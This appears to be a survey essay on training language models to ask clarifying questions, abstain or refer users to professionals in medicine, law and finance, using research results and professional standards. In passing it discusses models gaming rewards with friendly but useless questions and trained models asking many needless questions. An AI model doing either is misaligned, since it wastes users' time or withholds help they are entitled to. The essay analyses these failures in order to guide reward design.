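The raters' scores are 0.4 higher for giving the deadline than for asking the question, but the value of the conversation is 0.3 higher for asking. Under the earlier formula for preference training, with β = 0.1, an assistant that asked half the time before training would ask about 2% of the time after training on the raters' scores and about 95% of the time after training on the value of the conversation.

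A conversation-level reward, which scores the outcome of the whole conversation, favours asking a question only when that improves the expected outcome. If the tenant had named her city at the start, an immediate answer might be right 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.9. Asking first would still have an expected reward of 0.8, so the assistant would learn to answer immediately.

The low score for questions is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over an incomplete reply that asks a question, but describes this as speculation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example consistent with this. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, with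 extra steps the user hadn't requested, while another first asked about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first reply, although the code was wrong. When the researchers scored how the conversation went over the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

### Training on what happens next

Zhang and colleagues start with short, ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football". The model drafts six clarifying questions and a direct answer as possible first responses. A second model plays several users, each with a different answer in mind, and replies to the clarifying questions. The response that leads the most users to the answer they expected ranks highest, and a direct answer wins any tie. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked responses.

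They tested three small models on 1,960 questions. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model ranks the questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
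| Always asks, later answers rank the questions | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, later answers rank the replies | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in how the questions were ranked. Using the later answers to rank them improved all three models' results by 4 to 6 points. The model that could choose whether to ask gained much less over direct answers, and it chose poorly. The Llama 2 version matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

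Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. GPT-4 played the user in the test and had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that had only one answer, where there should have been little to clarify.

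CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. The model drafts a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation for a few turns. The researchers score the result, repeat the simulation and average the scores, so the reward for the draft is the average of

task success − length penalty + engagement score

The task success score is based on comparing the final result with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to 1, and another language model scores engagement.

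Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way for writing, programming and mathematics. They compared it with the same model without this training and with a version prompted to ask questions.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
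| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained column shows one of four versions, the one that did best in mathematics. The paper's main result, an 18.5% average improvement in task performance, is this version's average relative gain over the prompted model. In mathematics, it solved 4 more problems in every 100. On the writing task, the researchers also applied the three ingredients of the reward to the immediate reply alone, and the model did worse than with a reward that took later turns into account. This is fairly direct evidence for conversation-level reward, because the ingredients stayed the same.

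They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Users of the trained model reported 17.6% more satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained one. The prompted model asked many unnecessary questions, and one user complained that it repeated the same ones "over and over". A user of the trained model also said it had asked for information already given. The participants judged their own documents, and a writer can tell whether a personal statement sounds right much more easily than a tenant can tell whether a deadline is correct.

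### Follow-up questions to patients

Medical exam cases are convenient for testing how models ask questions, because a case can be split into facts and handed out one at a time. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question. A simulated patient held the rest of the record and answered follow-up questions from it.

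The models never asked questions unless they were given an explicit option to do so. With the option, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% compared with answering straight away. Some of their questions were repeats, and others had no answer in the record. When the researchers removed GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewrote each exchange as a paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to above its level without asking. The model had obtained useful facts but used them poorly when they arrived over several turns.

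Prompting worked better when the model had to explain and rate its confidence before each decision to ask or answer. Li and colleagues report that their best system closed 51.2% of the gap between starting with little information and having the whole record. That figure comes from GPT-3.5. Asking questions helped the stronger Llama 3 70B less, raising its accuracy from 58.5% to 60.9%, about 9% of the way to the 84.7% it reached with the whole record.

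*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model with a reward that gives credit for a right final answer and for each important fact its questions bring out. A fact's importance is measured by its Shapley value, which is how much more probable the right answer becomes, on average, when the fact is added to many combinations of the other facts. This value can be high for a symptom that means little alone but settles the diagnosis alongside two others.

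The credit for a question is the total weight of the new facts the model learns from the answer. Suppose the back patient's blood thinner has a weight of 0.6, an old stomach ulcer 0.3 and the length of his pain 0.1 (these weights are invented). Asking what tablets he takes would earn 0.6, asking how long his back has hurt would earn 0.1, and asking about the tablets again would earn nothing.

The researchers first search for simulated consultations that earn a high reward and fine-tune the model on them. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model on consultations it holds itself, giving more of the reward to the questions that produced more information. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA in English and CMB in Chinese, with part of each case withheld at the start.

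| Method | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Prompted to ask | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| MediQ's method | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 48.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuned on good consultations | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Same, then rewarded for the final answer | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Same, then rewarded for the final answer and for information | 55.6% | 59.3% |

Fine-tuning on right answers alone helped less than training on consultations, so learning more medicine doesn't fully explain the improvement. The separate credit for information made a large difference on CMB but added only 1 point on MedQA, less than the margin of about 1.3 points the researchers give for each score. Reinforcement learning also needed the example consultations. Without them, accuracy on MedQA was 35.6%, lower than for the untrained model prompted to ask.

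Both of these systems practised on simulated patients. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, stops a recorded conversation partway through and uses what the pharmacist went on to find out as a list of targets. A new question from the model scores 1 if it aims precisely at a target, 0.5 if it is merely relevant and 0 if it is neither. The model must also decide whether to continue or stop, and its reward is

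s(1 + wa)

Here a is the score for the question, w is the weight given to good questions, and s is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the pharmacist's and 0 otherwise. A further term adjusts for format and length. With w = 1, a precise question receives a reward of 2 and an irrelevant one receives 1, but any question receives 0 if the pharmacist would have stopped by then.

On 400 held-out conversations, Qwen2.5 7B's share of precisely aimed questions rose from 13% to 41%, and it recognised when to stop 93% of the time, up from 16%. Fine-tuning the model to copy the pharmacists' next line taught it fairly well when to stop, but its share of precise questions fell to 8%. Two good pharmacists may ask the same things in a different order, and a model that copies one of them line by line doesn't learn which facts both were trying to find out.

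A 32-billion-parameter version went into a public service that questions users about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week live trial, the service obtained complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's own measures. Users bought something 1.87 times as often as in past conversations with human staff.

That purchase rate is weak evidence of whether the medicine suited the buyer. The best advice for some callers is to buy nothing and see a doctor, and an assistant that learned to give it more often would lower the rate. The paper also describes the model's performance inconsistently, as superior to that of human experts in the abstract but comparable in the conclusion.

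### Asking too often, and asking for the wrong thing

A model can look better at asking because it asks more often. CollabLLM and ProMed both test their models on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. The last column shows the share of ambiguous questions where the model asked for clarification, minus the share of clear questions where it did the same, so a model that always asks would score zero.

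| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 6.7 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 60.2% | 51.9% | 8.3 |
| ProMed | 79.5% | 65.7% | 13.8 |

Both kinds of training improved the model's judgement but also made it ask many more needless questions. Ding and colleagues defend this as desirable caution in high-stakes fields. That is reasonable for a drug dose, but a tenant who has already named her city would find the extra questions tiresome. Neither model was trained on this test, so each might do better on conversations like those in its training.

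*QuestBench* (2025) is a narrower test of question choice, in which a model must pick the question that would make a problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question in 91% of the school mathematics problems, which each lack one necessary value, but in only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well in mathematics but scored only 8% in planning. Those models are now old, but the contrast is relevant to advice because one missing number in a short sum is easy to spot, while a legal problem may have several gaps, only one of which affects the outcome.

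Newer work with the mathematics problems suggests that models can notice missing information and still not act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families on these and other unanswerable questions. The models declined to answer less reliably than people or versions of the same models without the reasoning training. They usually identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. A reward for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. This reward applies to a single reply, so it could help a model admit that a fact is missing, but the model would still have to learn which question to ask the user.

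### Finance and law

Zhong and colleagues replay professional reviews in finance and, much like Learn-to-Ask, set their targets from evidence that the reviewers later obtained. The reviewers had asked for more evidence at 583 of the 680 moments in the test, so a model that always asked would match their decision 86% of the time without understanding any of the cases. Zhong and colleagues therefore give credit only if the model asks and its request matches something still unresolved. The requests are for documents such as proof of who owns a company, so the results may not apply to a saver who forgets to mention a debt.

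*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to personal advice. It simulates investors matched to the behaviour of 7,199 real users and tests each one on Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026, with and without an adviser. The investors can consult the adviser, respond to its advice and trade. Advisers whose replies were more accurate and personal did not produce proportionally better results for the investors. A reward for good replies may therefore be a poor substitute for a reward based on outcomes, even in a simulation.

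However, developers would need to choose the training outcome carefully. The total score in this test includes measures of business value as well as investment results, so an adviser trained on it could learn to serve the fund company at the investor's expense. The test also doesn't separate the effect of asking questions from the effects of everything else an adviser does.

The evidence that asking improves the final advice is strongest in medicine. In MediQ and ProMed, better questioning led to more right answers, but the patients were simulated and the answers came from exams. Learn-to-Ask involved real users, but it measured question quality and the number of purchases, not whether anyone got better. In finance, the best support is a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, in which one question made the recommended share of stocks much more stable. In law, the benefit is still extrapolated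 from the other two fields. LexPilot ranks replies by how they handle missing facts, but it doesn't show whether a client who then supplied those facts would get better advice.

A legal version could borrow its design from *ALFA* (2025), which uses MediQ's simulated patient. The same model always decides when to stop asking and what to conclude, while different models write the questions, so any change in accuracy must come from the questions. For the tenant, the researchers would need invented disputes and the correct deadline for each possible location.

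### Simulated patients and real ones

Simulated patients answer questions more reliably than real patients, who forget things, misunderstand the question or leave out what embarrasses them. Li and colleagues chose a simulated patient that answers by selecting relevant facts from the record, because it stayed faithful to the record far more often than the alternatives. Changing the model that played the patient made little difference to ProMed's accuracy, even when the researchers gave the patients different personalities. But all these patients worked from the same complete record, so the check doesn't cover people who lack the information. Simulated patients were also poor stand-ins for the human participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

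The record may also contain facts that a patient at home couldn't know. ProMed's cases include laboratory results, so a model can earn credit by asking for a white blood cell count. The man with the sore back can probably describe his morning tablets, but he may not remember their names.

Models can also learn to ask questions that earn reward without helping the user. CollabLLM's reward includes points for engagement, which a friendly but useless question might earn, although the length penalty and the score for task success work against this. Wei and colleagues found a different risk in the pharmacists' records. Pharmacists often ask whether a customer is pregnant, and a model that earned credit for this could learn to ask everybody. The researchers therefore tried to keep such general questions out of the targets. But "Do you take any other medicines?" is also a general question, and it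 would protect the man with the sore back. Their method also gives a model no credit for a safety question that the pharmacist forgot to ask. The researchers suggest a penalty for ending a conversation without asking about something critical, such as allergies.

Users who leave are harder to study with these methods, since a simulated user normally stays until the end. Participants in Wu and colleagues' trial had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so the trial couldn't measure how many would have given up.

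In the invented example, losing tenants matters more than asking them questions they can't answer. If a tenant stays but can't answer, the assistant can still give its guess, which is right half the time. Asking is then worthwhile if more than 25% of tenants know the answer. If tenants who dislike the question leave with nothing, asking is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of all tenants stay. The assistant could reduce this risk by including its best guess with the question, clearly marked as a guess. Tenants who left would still have the guess, and asking would be worthwhile if more than 25% replied. The same approach would be dangerous for the man with the sore back, who might buy the suggested painkiller without reading the question about his tablets.

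## Can professional norms on uncertainty and referral guide rewards?

Rewards built from recorded consultations inherit the professionals' oversights, such as a safety question that a pharmacist forgot to ask. The professions also teach and enforce written standards for what their members should do when they don't know enough. Developers could base rewards on those standards instead, although they were written for human advisers, many of whom don't meet them.

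### Duties to ask, refer or stop

Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, which most American states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to represent clients competently, with the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the case.

Under the official comments on Rule 1.1, a lawyer may take on an unfamiliar kind of case after the necessary study, or may bring in another lawyer with established competence in the field. The feasibility of a referral is one factor in judging competence. Competent work under the comments also includes inquiring into the facts of the problem, so a lawyer who told the tenant her deadline without asking where the flat was would not meet the standard.

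Financial rules focus on the client's circumstances. Under Regulation Best Interest, a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. The broker must consider the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, time horizon and risk tolerance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explicitly forbids a firm to make a personal recommendation without the information it needs to assess suitability. That information includes regular financial commitments where relevant, so an adviser should learn about the saver's credit card payments before recommending the index fund.

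None of these rules sets a confidence threshold. A lawyer could be 95% sure of the deadline and still have skipped a necessary question. The lack of a threshold makes the duties easier to turn into rewards, because it is easier for a grader to check whether an assistant asked where the flat was than whether it was really 95% sure.

### Uncertainty in medical training

Medical educators want doctors to have "uncertainty tolerance", but they disagree about what it is. Hillen and colleagues (2017), in *Tolerance of uncertainty*, reviewed 18 measures of it and found that the measures defined both "uncertainty" and "tolerance" inconsistently. The paper's own definition covers all the thoughts, feelings and actions, good and bad, that follow when people realise they don't know something. A reward for a model can score only the actions.

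Greater tolerance of uncertainty isn't always better. Han and Hofmann (2025), in *Uncertainty tolerance in healthcare*, cite evidence linking low tolerance to unnecessary treatment, but also arguments that discomfort with uncertainty can prompt curiosity and research. They object to defining tolerance by its results, which nobody knows when they have to decide, and instead define it as the capacity to adapt to the person and the situation. The same objection applies to rewards that depend only on the outcome, because an assistant that guesses the tenant's deadline correctly gets the same reward as one that asked first.

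Medical teaching often discourages tolerance of uncertainty. Simpkin and Schwartzstein (2016), in *Tolerating Uncertainty*, describe teachers who urge trainees to "put your money down" on a diagnosis after hearing a few facts. They also complain that multiple-choice exams teach students that there is always a right answer. Nine years later, Kalai and colleagues made much the same complaint about tests for language models. Simpkin and Schwartzstein want exams to allow more than one right answer and doctors to speak of "hypotheses" instead of "diagnoses". Their paper is an opinion article, so it doesn't show that these changes produce better doctors.

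Doctors have a vocabulary for degrees of doubt, and it affects patients' care. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another test, while definite pneumonia calls for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, which they had sorted into five levels. The models often preserved fewer than half of the original expressions and struggled to distinguish neighbouring levels.

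### How penalties affect human candidates

Dutch medical schools used to give students a direct reason to admit ignorance. Roughly 10,000 students took the same 200-question progress test four times a year. It covered what a graduate should know, so first-year students couldn't answer most of it. Students could choose a question mark instead of an answer and score zero for that question. *The progress test of medicine*, an account of the Dutch experience, explains that the schools wanted students to learn that they couldn't know everything.

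In *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, students lost 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with k options. Under the earlier threshold formula, answering raised a student's expected score whenever their chance of being right was above 1/k, or 25% with four options. A student who was 30% sure of an answer therefore had good reason to give it, but that would be too little confidence for recommending a painkiller.

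*The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) examined what a test measures when it offers a "don't know" option and penalises errors. In the experiment, 337 Dutch radiology trainees took one test of about 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a penalty of one point per error, and a similar test with neither. After allowing for training, gender and group, trainees' knowledge, as measured by the test without penalties, explained 27% of the variation in scores on the other test. Use of "don't know", including differences between men and women, explained another 8%.

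Men who chose "don't know" on 10 more questions in every 100 scored about 4 points lower than men with similar knowledge and training. If skipping those questions caused the whole difference, they would have got about 70% of them right, well above the 50% break-even point for answering. For women the difference was about 2.5 points. Women chose "don't know" slightly more often but used it better, and the scoring gave neither sex an overall advantage.

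The penalties also made the scores more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability averaged 0.74 with penalties and 0.62 without. In nine of ten comparisons, the test without penalties would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be as reliable. The choice is between random error from guessing and a bias against cautious candidates. Ravesloot and colleagues add that the bias may be acceptable if the test is also meant to measure how well future doctors judge their own knowledge.

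A larger study suggests that students who leave questions blank may know some of the answers. The Dutch schools have since moved to a test that adapts its difficulty to the student and has no question mark option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,914 students' results on the old and new tests. Among students with similar scores on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one.

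An invented example shows how this could happen. On 100 true-or-false questions, one student gets 60 right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 blank, while another gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Both score 40 when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. If everyone had to answer and the cautious student got 14 of her 20 blanks right, she would finish ahead, with 74 right answers to 70. Among the real students, the pattern was strongest in the first year and weaker later. When van Wijk and colleagues grouped fifth-year students with similar habits, the pattern mostly reversed within each group. They suggest that some experienced students had learned to use the option not to answer strategically, but they had no direct evidence of the students' reasons.

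Other ways of marking can reduce the effect of caution. In elimination testing, candidates cross out the options they believe are wrong and get credit for partial knowledge. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that it led to fewer blank answers than negative marking and, in one exam, a smaller gap between men and women. Scored the same way, an assistant would get some credit for narrowing the tenant's deadline to two possibilities.

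Net scores for models have the same weakness as the old progress test. An exam board can't control how often a nervous student answers, but a developer can adjust how often a model does by setting a cut-off outside the model.

### Comparisons with doctors

Script concordance tests measure how far a new fact changes someone's judgement. A candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, learns one more fact, and says whether it makes the suggestion more or less likely to be right, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. Suppose the man with the sore back seems to have a strained muscle, and the new fact is that he can't pass urine. That should count heavily against a simple strain, because it can mean pressure on the nerves at the base of his spine. An irrelevant fact, such as his being left-handed, should get a 0.

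Candidates' answers are judged against those of a panel of experts. In the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer earns a full point and less popular ones earn proportionally less. If six of ten experts chose −2, three chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. A candidate who answers correctly can therefore lose points when most of the panel is wrong.

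McCoy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 such questions from ten datasets (PC Med Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). The best of ten models scored 67.8% (The Gateway, *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*). The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students, but worse than experts and senior residents (doctors late in their specialist training). They treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although the two ranked differently on other medical tests.

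ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that some tuning meant to make models more helpful increased their overconfidence. That would support the preference-training explanation, but confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after tuning. The models in the study are also old. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the script concordance test a deliberately constrained proxy, because a score on it doesn't show how well a model expresses uncertainty in its own words.

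In a separate 2026 study by Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, models similarly struggled at the start of a case, when they had little information, but were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data. Newer models generally did better, with overall scores ranging from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models judge whether answers to German medical questions were right or wrong. Both groups had the same instruction to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The table shows how often they abstained, with questions grouped by how difficult the physicians found them.

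| Rater | Easiest | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that abstained most, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, agreed least with the physicians' verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, yet it agreed with the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time, close to the 88.3% average agreement between individual physicians and their colleagues. Abstaining more often did not indicate better judgement here. But because Gemini never abstained, its wrong verdicts came with no signal that a physician should check them.

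The models were grading answers with a sample answer provided, not advising patients, and most ran with little or no reasoning. The study's design also partly explains the physicians' rising abstention, because the same physicians rated the difficulty and decided when to abstain. A physician who doesn't know a subject is likely to call the question hard and decline to judge it. So Philipp and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a matched test of how well people and models know their limits.

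### A reward rule from each field

The table turns one duty from each field into an illustrative, untested reward rule. These rules go further than HealthBench's credit for sending someone to hospital by also specifying when asking a question or making a referral should earn nothing.

| | Medicine: limits of competence | Law: competent representation | Finance: suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a question when | A missing fact could make the treatment unsafe | The applicable rule depends on a missing fact | A missing fact would change the recommendation |
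| Reward a referral when | There is a warning sign, or the decision needs an examination | The assistant can't confirm the rule, and the user can reach a lawyer or advice service | The user needs a personal recommendation but can't supply the necessary facts |
| Give nothing for | Naming a drug before asking, or "see a doctor" with no indication of how soon | One deadline for an unstated place, or "consult a lawyer" with no suggestion of where to find one | A portfolio based on an incomplete profile, or a question whose answer changes nothing |

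The medical rule works for the man with the sore back, but it could reward the wrong response in an emergency. Suppose a woman writes that her husband has taken too many heart tablets and she can't wake him. The name of the tablets and the number he took both affect treatment, so the assistant could earn credit for asking about them while he gets worse. It should tell her to call an ambulance before it asks anything. A developer could cancel the credit for questions whenever there is a warning sign, but the assistant might then treat harmless symptoms, such as a tingling foot, as emergencies and cause the harms of needless referral. To prevent this, the training cases would need to include many such harmless symptoms.

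The legal rule gives the wrong result when the user can't reach help in time. Suppose the tenant has a hearing at nine tomorrow morning and the advice line opens at ten. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a referral 0.6, the assistant should refer her unless it is more than 80% sure of its answer. But if only a quarter of tenants in her position could find a lawyer before the hearing, a referral is worth 0.15 points on average, and the assistant should answer if it is more than about 58% sure. The reward for a referral should therefore depend on whether the user can act on it.

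The comments on Rule 1.1 make a similar exception for emergencies. A lawyer without the usual skill may help if referral or consultation would be impractical, but should do only what is reasonably necessary. An assistant could apply this by explaining how to ask the court for more time and leaving the argument about the deposit for later.

The financial rule can require too much information. If the saver says that his card charges 24% interest and asks whether to pay it off before buying the fund, he almost certainly should, whatever his age or tax status. An assistant that learned to complete the whole investment profile first would annoy him without improving the answer. The duties regulators impose apply to recommendations, so an adviser can still explain how expensive credit card debt is. But an assistant could also avoid those duties by calling all its advice general information.

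One safeguard is to change a single fact, as Bakshi and colleagues did with risk tolerance, and see whether the advice changes. Ross and Lo's results show the danger of grading explanations alone. When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, two judging models usually found its explanations more specific and thorough, but the portfolios it gave different clients became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

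Rewarding a model for changing its advice could teach it to react to every fact, even irrelevant ones, a behaviour McCoy and colleagues had already found. To avoid this, financial advisers could borrow from the script concordance test and specify in advance how much each fact should affect the recommendation, for example that a saver's debt should change it but the colour of his car should not.

### Limits of the professional model

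Professionals are often overconfident too, so a model trained to copy them would pick up this fault. Simpkin and Armstrong (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, report that clinicians rarely tell patients about uncertainty and that medical culture often equates it with ignorance or failure. This is a good reason to base rewards on the written duties instead of ordinary consultations, but a weaker reason to avoid using professionals as graders. The physicians in the German study did abstain when they had a label for abstaining and no patient was present, so some of their usual confidence may be for the patient's benefit.

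Professionals may also refer people to protect themselves, just as a doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that helps the doctor's defence more than the patient. Simpkin and Schwartzstein link doctors' discomfort with uncertainty to excessive testing, which can produce false alarms and further harm. Developers have a similar incentive, because they can be sued over a model's advice and a referral is usually the easiest answer to defend in court. Records of when professionals referred people are therefore a doubtful training target. A better target might be the receiving professional's judgement of whether the visit was needed.

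The duties are meant for advisers who can do things an assistant can't, and this difference is the hardest to remove. A doctor can test the man's reflexes, a pharmacist can read the label on his morning tablets, and either can arrange to check on him later. If they are careless, a regulator can stop them practising. The Financial Conduct Authority's duty falls on the firm, so an authorised firm that gave advice through a model would still be responsible for that advice. But the developer of a general chat assistant is not usually such a firm, and no professional body can strike off a model. An assistant should refer the man sooner than a doctor with the same facts would, because it can't examine him or check later whether he has got worse.
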